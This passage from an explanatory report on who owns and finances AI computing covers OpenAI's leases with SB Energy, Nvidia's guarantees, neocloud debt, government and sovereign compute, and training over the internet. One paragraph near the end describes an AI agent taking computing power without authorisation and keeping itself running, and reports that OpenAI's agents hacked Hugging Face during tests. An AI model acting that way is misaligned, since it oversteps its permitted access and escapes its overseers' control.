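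OpenAI also became a part-owner of SB Energy, its landlord in Milam County. OpenAI and SoftBank each put $500 million into the company, which also gave OpenAI *warrants*, rights to acquire shares later, for becoming its main tenant there. Hindustan Times' *The $5.5 Billion Perk SoftBank’s Data-Center Venture Offered to Land OpenAI* reports that the warrants were worth $3.6 billion in January and $5.5 billion by the end of June. SB Energy will record their cost as a reduction in its rental income, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*, so they work much like a rent discount.

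Anthropic has chosen a similar arrangement. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partner companies buy the land, secure the power, and build and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the computing from them. The partners will hold the sites, despite the title of finanzen.at's *Anthropic Says It's Building Its Own Data Centers* (2026), which puts Anthropic's first commitments at $125.2 billion in lease payments over five years.

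### Nvidia's guarantees in Ohio

Control over the design did not solve OpenAI's credit problem, and a much larger project made it harder. In August 2026 OpenAI signed 17 leases for about 8 GW of IT power on a campus that SB Energy is planning in Pike County, Ohio. Nvidia (2026) announced that SB Energy would build, own and operate the data centre and that OpenAI would rent it for 20 years. To help SB Energy borrow, Nvidia agreed to cover some of the loss if OpenAI defaults.

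Nvidia (2026) set out the main terms in its quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The guarantees cover nine buildings with a combined 4.25 GW of IT power, and Nvidia can owe at most $105 billion in total. Each guarantee generally takes effect when its building's lease begins, the first in the fiscal year that starts in January 2028. Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent, and the guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. In exchange, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions.

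SB Energy's own filings show what would happen after a missed payment. Perera (2026), a finance blogger, has gone through the guarantee for the first building, which SB Energy filed on 19 November 2026. The tenant is Vela I Holdings, an OpenAI affiliate, and another OpenAI company guarantees its lease. If Vela stops paying:

1. SB Energy sends a default notice to Vela and a copy to Nvidia. Vela then has a period in which to pay.
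2. If Vela does not, Nvidia may pay in its place to keep the lease alive, but nothing obliges it to.
3. If the default qualifies under the guarantee, Nvidia has time to check the claim and may choose a remedy. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* lists the choices: take over the lease, have the building let again, start a sale, allow the lease to end, or wait for up to a year while covering the project's costs.
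4. If a new tenant or buyer pays too little, Nvidia owes the remaining shortfall up to the cap.

OpenAI has promised to repay any money Nvidia pays under the guarantees, but it would probably be unable to do so if it were insolvent. Nvidia said on 17 November 2026 that it had paid nothing under them.

Nvidia's report defines its guarantees by reference to portions of the lease and power payments, so The Next Web and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio* simplify slightly when they describe them as backing the value of the buildings rather than OpenAI's rent. The cap also suggests that the guarantees cover more than buildings, since it works out at about $25 billion per gigawatt, twice the $12 billion that Epoch AI assumes for a building, land and utility works. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* reports that the guaranteed value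 includes power and transmission costs. Epoch AI's figure may also be too low for this kind of project. According to Quartr's summary, SB Energy plans to spend $173 billion on 8.8 GW of data centres, or nearly $20 billion per gigawatt, excluding servers.

The guarantee gives Nvidia considerable influence over buildings it does not own. It determines whose chips go into them, and after a default Nvidia could choose to become the tenant. Perera also points to a clause that allows SB Energy to sell a building with its lease but keep the right to Nvidia's payments. If OpenAI then defaulted, the new owner would bear the loss and SB Energy would collect from Nvidia. No filing shows that anyone has used the clause.

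It is less clear who will own the chips in Ohio. Hindustan Times reports that Nvidia has discussed financing OpenAI's purchase of them, while Fortune (2026) refers to Nvidia hardware leased to OpenAI. SB Energy warns investors that its board may face conflicts of interest when enforcing a lease against a tenant that is also a shareholder. None of SB Energy's data centres was operating in November 2026.

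### Neocloud debt

Neoclouds have a similar credit problem, and they must pay for chips as well as halls long before customers pay them. IT-Online reports that, according to the research firm GlobalData, they spend far more cash than they generate and their net debt has risen sharply since the start of 2026. Nscale, for example, has made commitments far ahead of its income. Observer reports that it had about 25,000 chips running out of roughly 289,000 installed or on order, and that its revenue was a little over $100 million a quarter, while its signed contracts were worth about $18 billion a year.

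Nvidia supports the neoclouds partly because they buy its chips. Its quarterly report lists $3.5 billion of guarantees on their leases and $36 billion of commitments to rent computing from them, typically for six years. A neocloud can stop supplying Nvidia and sell the capacity to someone who pays more, so in practice the commitment guarantees it a minimum income, which it can show to lenders.

Such support can be combined with other financing at the same site. Perera reports that Nvidia guarantees up to $860.3 million of rent at one site in Texas, while separate loans of up to $1.85 billion pay for equipment. The borrower starts repaying the principal when Microsoft's first payment is due. The landlord, the equipment lenders, Nvidia and Microsoft therefore all have an interest in the site, but only the landlord owns the building.

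GlobalData warns that if demand slows, chip makers, neoclouds, customers and lenders could all lose money at once. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, rejects the charge of "circular financing" and says that computing capacity, rather than demand, limits the AI labs' growth. Even if she is right today, neoclouds have to repay their debt over several years, and demand may change in that time. Lenders were already becoming choosier in November 2026, according to the chief executive of Keel, a data-centre landlord that was looking for tenants with investment-grade credit (Benzinga, *Keel Infrastructure Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

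### The move to smaller sites

Gigawatt campuses take years to build, and developers need capacity now. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been looking at existing data centres of only 20 to 30 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, which draws on a September 2026 CNBC report. Both have explored deals in the Nordic countries and discussed sites in the United States, and Anthropic has also explored deals in Britain.

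These sites already have power, so they avoid the wait for a grid connection. They also avoid much of the local opposition that blocked 45 American projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Their size suits inference better than large training runs, whose chips must stay synchronized.

A site of 20 to 30 MW would hold 20,000 to 30,000 H100-equivalents, by the rule of thumb that 10,000 of them need 10 MW. That is more than Meta used to train Llama 3 405B. About 40 sites of 25 MW would match the power capacity of a one-gigawatt campus. If developers come to rely heavily on these smaller sites, a single model could run in buildings with dozens of landlords, each with its own lease, utility and maintenance staff.

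### Who supplies the power

Most data centres buy electricity from the grid. A utility owns the lines outside the site, and the site's owner usually owns equipment inside it. In Ohio, the draft terms that Pike County (2026) published count the on-site substations as part of SB Energy's project but treat the power plants and transmission lines separately. AEP Ohio, the state's main transmission utility, is working with SB Energy on $4.2 billion of new transmission, which SB Energy has promised to pay for so that other customers do not have to, according to the Department of Energy. The project's first 800 MW, due in 2028, should use mostly existing lines.

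A *power purchase agreement* is a long-term contract to buy a particular plant's output. The buyer gets a predictable price, and the plant's owner can borrow against the promised income. For instance, SB Energy's 900 MW solar farm supplies a Google data centre, according to SiliconANGLE. Under many such contracts, the buyer does not own the plant and receives the electricity over the public grid, so the contract does not protect it from a failure of the local lines.

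A site with *behind-the-meter* power has its own power plant. Nscale's West Virginia campus will rely entirely on its own gas generators, with no grid connection. No utility will be able to disconnect it, but it will depend on a steady supply of gas and have no grid to fall back on. SB Energy plans to power the Milam County site with new solar panels and batteries (pv magazine USA, 2026).

The planned plant in Ohio doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Bloomberg's *SoftBank-Backed Firm to File for IPO on Data Center Ambition* (2026) reports that it would burn gas, produce 9.2 GW and cost an estimated $33 billion. Although it would stand near the campus, SB Energy has promised to make spare electricity available to the grid. Nvidia's announcement names SB Energy and SoftBank as the builders, while The Next Web reports that the US government owns the plant and that Japan is financing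 it under a trade deal. Both could be true, since the company that builds a plant doesn't have to own it.

A few AI companies now have a direct stake in generation, beyond the backup generators that most large sites have:

- Alphabet agreed in December 2025 to buy Intersect, a developer of power plants and data centres, for $4.75 billion plus debt.
- xAI, now part of SpaceX, formed a joint venture with the turbine supplier Solaris in 2025 to power its data centres around Memphis. Solaris held 50.1% and xAI the rest.
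- OpenAI has only an indirect interest, through its shares and warrants in SB Energy.

Anthropic relies on its partners for power, as it does for buildings.

### Who supplies the cooling

Cooling has two stages, which often have different owners. Equipment in the servers takes heat away from the chips, and equipment outside the halls then releases it into the air. In older designs, fans blow cool air over the chips. The densest AI racks need *liquid cooling at the chip*, in which coolant runs through metal plates attached to the processors. The coolant circulates in a closed loop and needs little topping up, but the equipment outside must still release its heat.

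Outside the building, operators choose mainly between *air-cooled chillers* and *evaporative towers*. The chillers work like large air conditioners and use hardly any water, but they need more electricity, especially on hot days. The towers use less electricity because they remove heat by evaporating water. Evaporating a litre removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a site removing 100 MW this way around the clock would lose about 3.6 million litres a day. Either system can be combined with liquid cooling at the chip, so a claim that a site's cooling is "closed-loop" does not by itself show how much water the site uses.

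| Equipment | Who usually supplies and runs it | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid cooling at the chip | The server owner supplies the plates on the chips; the landlord of a turnkey site supplies the pipes that lead to them and usually runs the pumps | An initial fill and occasional top-ups, from the building's supply |
| Air-cooled chillers | The building's owner, or a contractor | Very little |
| Evaporative towers | The building's owner, or a contractor | A continuous supply, usually from a local water utility or the site's own wells |

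This division means that heat can pass from one company's equipment to another's. Under SB Energy's model, the customer's responsibility begins at the server, so a leak or blockage there could involve both parties. The lease has to specify who may shut off the coolant and who pays for damaged chips. The arrangement is more complicated in Milam County, where OpenAI controls the design of a cooling system that SB Energy owns and operates.

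According to The Next Web, OpenAI has promised a closed loop with air cooling for the Ohio campus and says the campus will use about as much water as an office building. Air-cooled chillers make that plausible, but they increase electricity demand. SB Energy and SoftBank plan at least 10 GW of generation to support 8 GW of IT power, and cooling accounts for part of the difference.

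## How much do governments own or operate?

Governments and universities owned about 60% of the computing power in the world's known AI supercomputers in 2019 and about 15% in March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80% over the same period. Systems with mixed ownership make up the rest.

### The shift from public to private ownership

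Epoch AI estimates that public capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year over that period, while private capacity grew by a factor of 2.7. Over six years, those rates multiply public capacity by about 34 and private capacity by nearly 400.

Governments built the leading supercomputers of 2019 for research in many sciences, and their budgets for them rose slowly. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, cost about $200 million in 2025 prices. The hardware of Colossus, the largest system in March 2025, cost about $7 billion. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts American public spending on AI contracts and grants at $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, compared with $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone.

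*Trends in AI Supercomputers* counts a system as private if a company owns it, and as public if a government body or a university does. A "public/private" system has both private and public owners, or is a private project that got more than 25% of its funding from a government. State-owned companies fit this scheme badly. For example, Epoch AI lists the systems of Humain, a Saudi state company, as public/private.

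The data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, and one more large system could noticeably change the shares. Governments tend to publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true public share was probably below 15%. Classified machines would raise it by an amount outsiders cannot estimate.

Epoch AI was still giving the 2025 figure of 80% in December 2026, but its estimates of who owns AI chips limit how large the public share could have been at the end of 2025. By those estimates, the five hyperscalers had 71%, and CoreWeave and SpaceX together had about 7% more. That leaves at most about 22% for governments, and this remainder also includes dozens of smaller cloud companies and every company in China.

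Stanford HAI counts more public or public-private AI supercomputers in China (85 up to 2025) than in Europe and Central Asia (44) or North America (41). But the count gives a small university cluster the same weight as a national flagship system, so China's lead doesn't mean that its government has the most computing power.

### Four forms of state involvement

In the simplest case, a government laboratory runs its own machine. The largest known example in March 2025 was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It had 22% of the performance of Colossus, or about 44,000 H100-equivalents. China's Sunway OceanLight has more than 100,000 processors, but few details are public and it is debatable whether they count as AI chips. The British government paid for Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and the University of Bristol runs it. Many public machines are much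 smaller. For example, a recent addition to France's Adastra supercomputer has 112 AMD processors.

A *state-owned company* can build on a larger scale and sell computing power. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched Humain in 2025. According to Epoch AI, Humain plans up to 500 MW of capacity over five years, starting with 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If each counts as about 2.5 H100s, the first phase would have roughly as much computing power as El Capitan. In China, the state-owned telephone companies China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom also run cloud services. Epoch AI gives a single total for Chinese companies, which does not show how much these three own.

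A *sovereign wealth fund*, which invests a state's money, can also take a share in a private project. MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi's fund Mubadala helped found, was one of the four initial investors in OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate programme. OpenAI's announcement did not give the size of MGX's contribution. The UAE and France have also announced plans to invest billions in a 1 GW campus in France. China's main state investment in this field is in chip production. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, puts this investment at close to $100 billion through one state-owned fund.

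The United States has no national fund of this kind, but its government has started to buy shares. It owns nearly 10% of the chip maker Intel, for which it paid $8.9 billion, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) puts the sum at $11.1 billion, which includes grants that Intel had already received. The percentage of shares a government owns is a poor guide to its control. The Intel stake came with no board seats, whereas the government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which is not a financial stake, allows it to veto plant closures and other major decisions.

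OpenAI was also in early talks in July 2026 about giving the government a 5% stake, then worth nearly $43 billion. The shares might have gone into a public fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil revenue. SAN reported that such a fund would probably need an act of Congress.

When the state gives a *public subsidy for a private site*, it pays part of the cost and may own nothing. According to the think tank interface, the EU plans five "AI gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a €20 billion fund is to cover about a third of their capital cost. At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, five sites of the minimum size would cost about $19 billion, less than the fund alone, so either the sites will be several times larger than the minimum, or they will cost far more to build, or much of the fund will be left over. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*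 would count even a company's gigafactory as public/private, because public money would cover more than a quarter of the cost.

### Who operates data centres outside the United States

A government that pays for a data centre may still need someone else to run it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined how often that operator is foreign. They asked an AI search tool the same question about "sovereign compute projects" for each of 193 countries, then checked the sources by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, none in the United States.

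Richardson and colleagues counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided the cloud service. They used investment as a rough measure of size because few projects had published their number of chips. The projects had a combined reported value of $360 billion.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
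| Chinese company, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic company outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one project in five but almost half of the total by value, because they tend to run the most expensive sites. Their share was 56% among projects with reported AI uses.

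American companies run between 48% and 84% of the projects by value, depending on how many of the projects with no identified operator are theirs. Among projects with a known operator, their share of value is 75%.

Richardson and colleagues also estimate that foreign companies operated about 53% of the value, but this includes Chinese companies operating in China. Chinese companies abroad accounted for only 1%. Counting the Chinese companies in China as domestic lowers the foreign share to about 49% and raises the domestic share from 11% to about 15%.

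The sample may favour projects with American operators because the search question also asked about partnerships with large companies. Some governments deliberately underreport their computing projects, and information on China is especially thin. The data end before the large Gulf agreements of 2025.

The operator's nationality matters because two governments can claim authority over the same building. The host country has authority over its territory, and the operator's home country may claim authority over its companies wherever they work. Chatham House cites the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities compel US-headquartered companies to provide data they store abroad.

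To estimate how far such American claims could reach, Richardson and colleagues add the capacity inside the United States to the American-operated part of the rest:

54% + (46% × 48%) ≈ 76% of the world's computing capacity

The 54% comes from a survey of hyperscale data centres, so it may not hold for all computing. A legal claim also doesn't guarantee control, because whether an American order would take effect in, say, Norway depends on the company's cooperation, Norwegian law, and any agreement between the two governments.

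### What "sovereign" compute means in practice

Many of these projects are called "sovereign", a term with no agreed definition. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of such projects, includes government-backed initiatives that serve an explicit national interest and put substantial public money into domestic computing, models or data. Stanford HAI defines AI sovereignty as a state's capacity to make independent decisions about AI systems in its jurisdiction. This definition is much harder to meet, because it depends on what the state can do without the consent of a foreign company or government.

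Of the more than 170 national projects for infrastructure or models in the index, over three fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. Selling servers and running a site both count as partnership, so these figures do not show how heavily each project depends on foreign companies.

Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud shows how control can be divided. A government department owns it, Oracle operates it, and Core42, part of the Emirati technology company G42, supplies the underlying infrastructure. CNAS lists more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and a budget of $3.54 billion. By Epoch AI's rate, a site of that size should cost about $400 million, so the budget probably covers much more than the data centre.

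As owner and host, the government can decide which agencies use the cloud and require their data to stay in the emirate. It can inspect the site, and in a serious dispute it could cut the power or seize the equipment. But it could not force Oracle to keep maintaining the system if the American government ordered the company to stop. New Nvidia chips also need American approval (see the section on stopping frontier AI systems).

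Losing Oracle would be a more immediate problem than losing Washington's approval for more chips. Without that approval, the chips already on site would keep working, although they would age and some would fail. If Oracle left, the government would need its own staff to run the cloud and the right to keep using Oracle's software. CNAS's description of the project covers neither point.

The UAE's largest project divides control in a similar way. G42 is to build a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi and operate it with several American companies. The first gigawatt is for Stargate UAE, which OpenAI is to use. The 2025 agreement behind the campus includes a plan for the United States to let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The UAE would gain income and bargaining power from the site, but its contracts with the American companies would determine how much computing it could use itself.

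A state has more control when public bodies both own and run the machine. In France, the national computing agency GENCI owns the Adastra extension and a public computing centre runs it, so no foreign operator could withdraw, but the processors are still American. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project for which they had information on the chips. China is the main exception to this dependence on American chips, since Huawei now supplies most of its new computing power.

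For most other countries, "sovereign" therefore describes who pays for a site, who may use it and where the data stay. It rarely means the country could build a replacement without foreign help.

### Does any government own a frontier model?

No public evidence shows that a government owns a frontier model. Governments do sponsor models. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that about 40% of the model projects in its index train a model from scratch instead of adapting an existing one. All the resulting models lag far behind the frontier. About two thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

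South Korea's A.X K1 is one of the larger state-backed models, with 519 billion weights, of which it uses 33 billion at a time. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained it on about 10 trillion *tokens*, or pieces of text, using up to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active weight per token:

6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

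That is about a fiftieth of 10²⁶ operations, a level the largest training runs probably passed in 2025. The government helped fund the model, but SK Telecom bought the chips, and the consortium published the weights for anyone to use.

A model behind the frontier can still be useful to a government. Switzerland trained Apertus from scratch, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the adapted model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. Britain, India, South Korea and Taiwan are among the few places with working state programmes for computing, models and data.

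A government that bought shares in a developer would not own its models. The company would still hold the weights, and a 5% shareholder could not demand a copy. But a government may not need to own anything to exert control. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake* reports that in 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to withdraw foreigners' access to its most advanced models, then lifted the suspension after Anthropic said it had made fixes.

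The clearest proof that a government owns a frontier model would be a law, budget or contract giving it title to the model's weights, together with independent tests showing that the model is at the frontier. A contract to use a private model would not be enough, even if the model ran on government servers, because the developer could keep title to the weights.

Hardware would be weaker evidence. If El Capitan ran at 40% of its theoretical 16-bit speed, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* assumes for training runs, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over two months. The laboratory has other work for the machine, and each of the five large American developers was using more than ten times as much computing power at the end of 2025. Still, a government could train a model on the scale of 2025's largest at a site smaller than Colossus.

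A classified model would also be missing from CNAS's index, which relies on public information. A government could train one at a secret site (the section on unannounced data centres covers the search for these) or on chips rented from a cloud company. If it rented the chips, outsiders might know about the site but take it for an ordinary commercial data centre.

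## Can groups that are neither companies nor governments run frontier AI?

A university, volunteer network or criminal gang that has the weights of a near-frontier model can run it on a single server with eight recent chips. Training such a model takes tens of thousands of chips, and there is no public evidence that such a group has done it.

Researchers often call these groups *nonstate actors*, though the term can also include companies. There are four main types:

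- *Universities and open-source collectives* train models in public, on hardware that they own, borrow or receive as a gift.
- *Volunteer networks* pool chips in many places over the internet to train one model.
- *Criminal groups* use AI for profit, often through accounts that belong to someone else.
- *Armed and terrorist groups* have used AI to make propaganda. Fears that they will use it for much worse rest on forecasts so far.

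These groups are not always clearly separate from companies and governments. Many universities are state-owned, but their researchers usually decide which models to train. Start-ups write the software for most volunteer networks.

### The cost of running a model

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about one trillion weights, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a similar figure for the top open models. The chips also need memory for the text they are processing, so thirteen H100s would barely be enough, and an operator would probably use sixteen. Eight of Nvidia's newer B200s, which fit in one server, have about 1,440 gigabytes of memory.

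Such a server rents for about $50 an hour, or $36,500 a month, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*, a post by a company that trains models over the internet. Buying one would cost about $370,000, assuming it draws 14 kilowatts and Epoch AI's rate of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking holds at this scale. The larger Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would need about three such servers at one byte per weight, or $110,000 a month in rent.

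*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that running the largest models has so far required fast connections between chips, so the chips have to be close together. Running stolen weights would require the same kind of hardware, though developers keep the size of most closed models secret.

The same rental price gives a rough cost for training. Epoch AI's estimates put xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A server with eight B200s can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations per second. At 30% of that speed, it completes about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ in an hour:

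5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3.9 × 10¹⁹ × $50 ≈ $640 million

The developer would need about 43,000 chips to finish in 100 days, which is within Barnett's range of 10,000 to 100,000 for a frontier model. The cost figure leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, but that much money would still rent one server for almost 1,500 years.

Large models well behind the frontier cost far less to train. The start-up Arcee AI trained its Trinity Large model on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips for just over 30 days. At the B200's rental price, that would cost a little over $9 million, which a rich university or a generous donor could afford.

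### Universities and open-source collectives

Universities have far less hardware than frontier developers. Stanford's *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2* describes a model with 32 billion weights that researchers trained on 192 H100 GPUs in the university's Marlowe cluster.

Marin, a project that began at Stanford in 2024, has gone further with donated computing. It publishes its code, data and training logs as it works, and all its full-time engineers now work for the nonprofit Open Athena. A small staff has not held it back. When Marin trained an earlier 32-billion-weight model on Google's chips, one person kept the run going on most days, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). The project had ten full-time staff by September 2026, when Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) described its largest run so far.

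That run is for a model with 535 billion weights, of which it uses 23 billion at a time. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gives 18 trillion tokens of training data and 1 December 2026 as the planned end of the main training phase. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per token:

6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

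This is slightly more than the figure for South Korea's state-backed A.X K1 and about a two-hundredth of the figure for Grok 4. The foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife provided the computing power. Open Athena acknowledges that most academic labs and nonprofits cannot obtain frontier-scale computing power.

Computing is also only part of the problem. After the main training phase, developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems, and good public data for this is scarce. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, puts Marin's previous model, with 67 billion weights, nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. (How far open models in general trail closed ones is a matter for the section on how capabilities spread.)

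### How training over the internet works

Home internet connections are much too slow for chips to exchange results after every training step, as they do in a data centre. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange for a model with 671 billion weights would take about eight days. Training the model requires about 235,000 exchanges, which would take some 5,000 years.

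The usual solution is to let each site work alone for longer and then send much less. Google DeepMind researchers showed in 2023 that this could work, with a method called DiLoCo. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, used a variant:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the weights.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes.
3. It works out how much each weight has changed and uploads a compressed version of those changes.
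4. Every site downloads the others' changes, adds the average to the starting weights and begins the next round.

The compression works by leaving most of the changes out. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each. A change took 2 bits for its size and 12 for its position, compared with 32 bits for every weight in an uncompressed update:

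(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

An update of 288 gigabytes therefore shrinks to about 2 gigabytes. The site keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to the next round's update, so small changes that repeatedly go in the same direction are eventually sent.

Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds per round, so the chips spent about 94.5% of their time training. They also give an upload limit of 110 megabits per second for each site, but uploading 2 gigabytes at that speed would take more than two minutes. The limit may instead have applied to each of a site's eight chips. Either way, the result doesn't show that an ordinary home connection would be enough.

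More sites also make training less efficient, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the computation. Extrapolating from this pattern, Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to get the same result.

Another limit of DiLoCo is that every site must hold the whole model. Covenant-72B was open to anyone, but each participant needed at least eight B200s, and few people have a server like that, which rents for $50 an hour. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes a system for more varied hardware, but it reports tests only up to one billion weights and predicts that models of 70 billion or more will need new strategies.

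The start-up Pluralis Research gets around the memory limit by dividing the model among participants. Each one holds a few of the model's layers, processes the data and passes the result to someone who holds the next layers. The parts must communicate constantly, so the system described in *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) compresses that traffic about a hundredfold. It trained at 63% of the efficiency of a central H100 cluster.

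Splitting the model also affects who can get a complete copy. Avraham and colleagues state that no single party ever possesses the full weights, so a participant could not simply leave with a copy. But Pluralis runs the service that saves the state of the training run, and it could presumably assemble the full model unless that service also keeps the parts separate.

### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

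| Run | Weights | Training operations | Participants | Gap to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience 40B, 2025 | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants only | About 1,700 times |
| Covenant-72B, published March 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 in total, about 17 per round | About 1,000 times |
| Pluralis-8B, published July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips | About 19,000 times |

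The operation counts again come from the rule of thumb. Grok 4 dates from July 2025, so the last column probably understates how far behind the frontier the two 2026 runs were at the time.

Some projects have announced larger models without training them fully. Macrocosmos trained Orion-100B, which has 100 billion weights, on 48 older Nvidia chips in five American data centres, but stopped after two days to save money. By then the model had trained on 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total. 0G advertises a method it has demonstrated with 107 billion weights, but calls it a framework, not a finished model.

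At the other extreme, Pluralis attracted more than 1,700 consumer chips to an earlier run, for a model of only 7.5 billion weights. So neither the number of weights nor the number of participants is a good measure of a run's scale.

Even the amount of computation is an imperfect guide to a model's quality. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Consilience scored 24.2%, about what a model would get by guessing among four answers. Its developer, Nous Research, had treated the run as a demonstration, and its *The Next Phase of Psyche* announced a move "from provability to performance". *ImportAI 449*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, said that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

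Epoch AI found that the computation used in the largest training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates continued, internet runs would catch up after about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that volunteers can gather enough chips. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. At that rate, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, a twenty-fifth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Bitcoin is a more encouraging precedent because its miners, who are paid, have built about $30 billion of equipment, and that much money could build a gigawatt AI site.

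The runs in the table suggest that growth has already slowed. Covenant-72B used less than twice as much computation as Consilience, and the later Pluralis-8B used much less than either.

Volunteer networks may contribute more by improving existing models. One way is to have the model attempt many problems and then train it on the scored attempts. Machines can generate attempts independently, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so slow connections matter less. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way for INTELLECT-2. Nous Research did all the later training of its 36-billion-weight Hermes 4.3 over the internet, on machines in several data centres. Both projects started from open-weight models that large Chinese companies had paid to train.

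### Criminal groups

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists theft, distillation, resold access and comparable open models as ways an organised criminal group might get around a developer's restrictions. The paper is theoretical. For illustration, it assumes that sophisticated adversaries need about a year on average to find a substitute for a withheld model.

In most documented cases, these groups used other people's systems. Microsoft sued one group in December 2024, alleging that its members used leaked customer credentials to enter accounts with AI services, then resold the access to others, who made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. The security firm Sysdig had described a similar theft earlier that year and calculated that it could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. Renting a server with eight B200 GPUs costs $1,200 a day, so a stolen account can give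 criminals far more computing than they might be willing to pay for.

Criminals have also hijacked AI hardware. The security firm Oligo reported in 2024 that attackers had taken over AI servers that their owners had left exposed to the internet. The attackers used many of them to mine cryptocurrency, which suggests they valued the chips more for quick income than for AI. Other criminals pay for an account, according to developers' reports of misuse (see the section on detecting copying, theft and use).

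None of these cases involved criminals training a frontier model. They have little reason to try when they can steal access to a better model or download one for free.

### Armed and terrorist groups

Public evidence of these groups using AI mostly concerns propaganda. Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors extremist material online, reported in 2023 that it had archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorist and violent extremist spaces. Making such images and text requires only widely available tools.

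The greater fear is that a capable model could help such a group develop weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks. An armed group with money could afford the server in the example above, but it would still need people who could run it and act on the model's answers. There is no public evidence of an armed or terrorist group training a large model. Barnett is more concerned about the period after someone else has trained a dangerous model, because governments would then have to monitor even small clusters.

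Another proposed case is an AI agent that obtains computing power without the owner's authorisation and keeps itself running there. The evidence is weak. Engadget reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during tests in July 2026, but breaking into a system is only one of the steps an agent would need to take.

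### Who depends on whom

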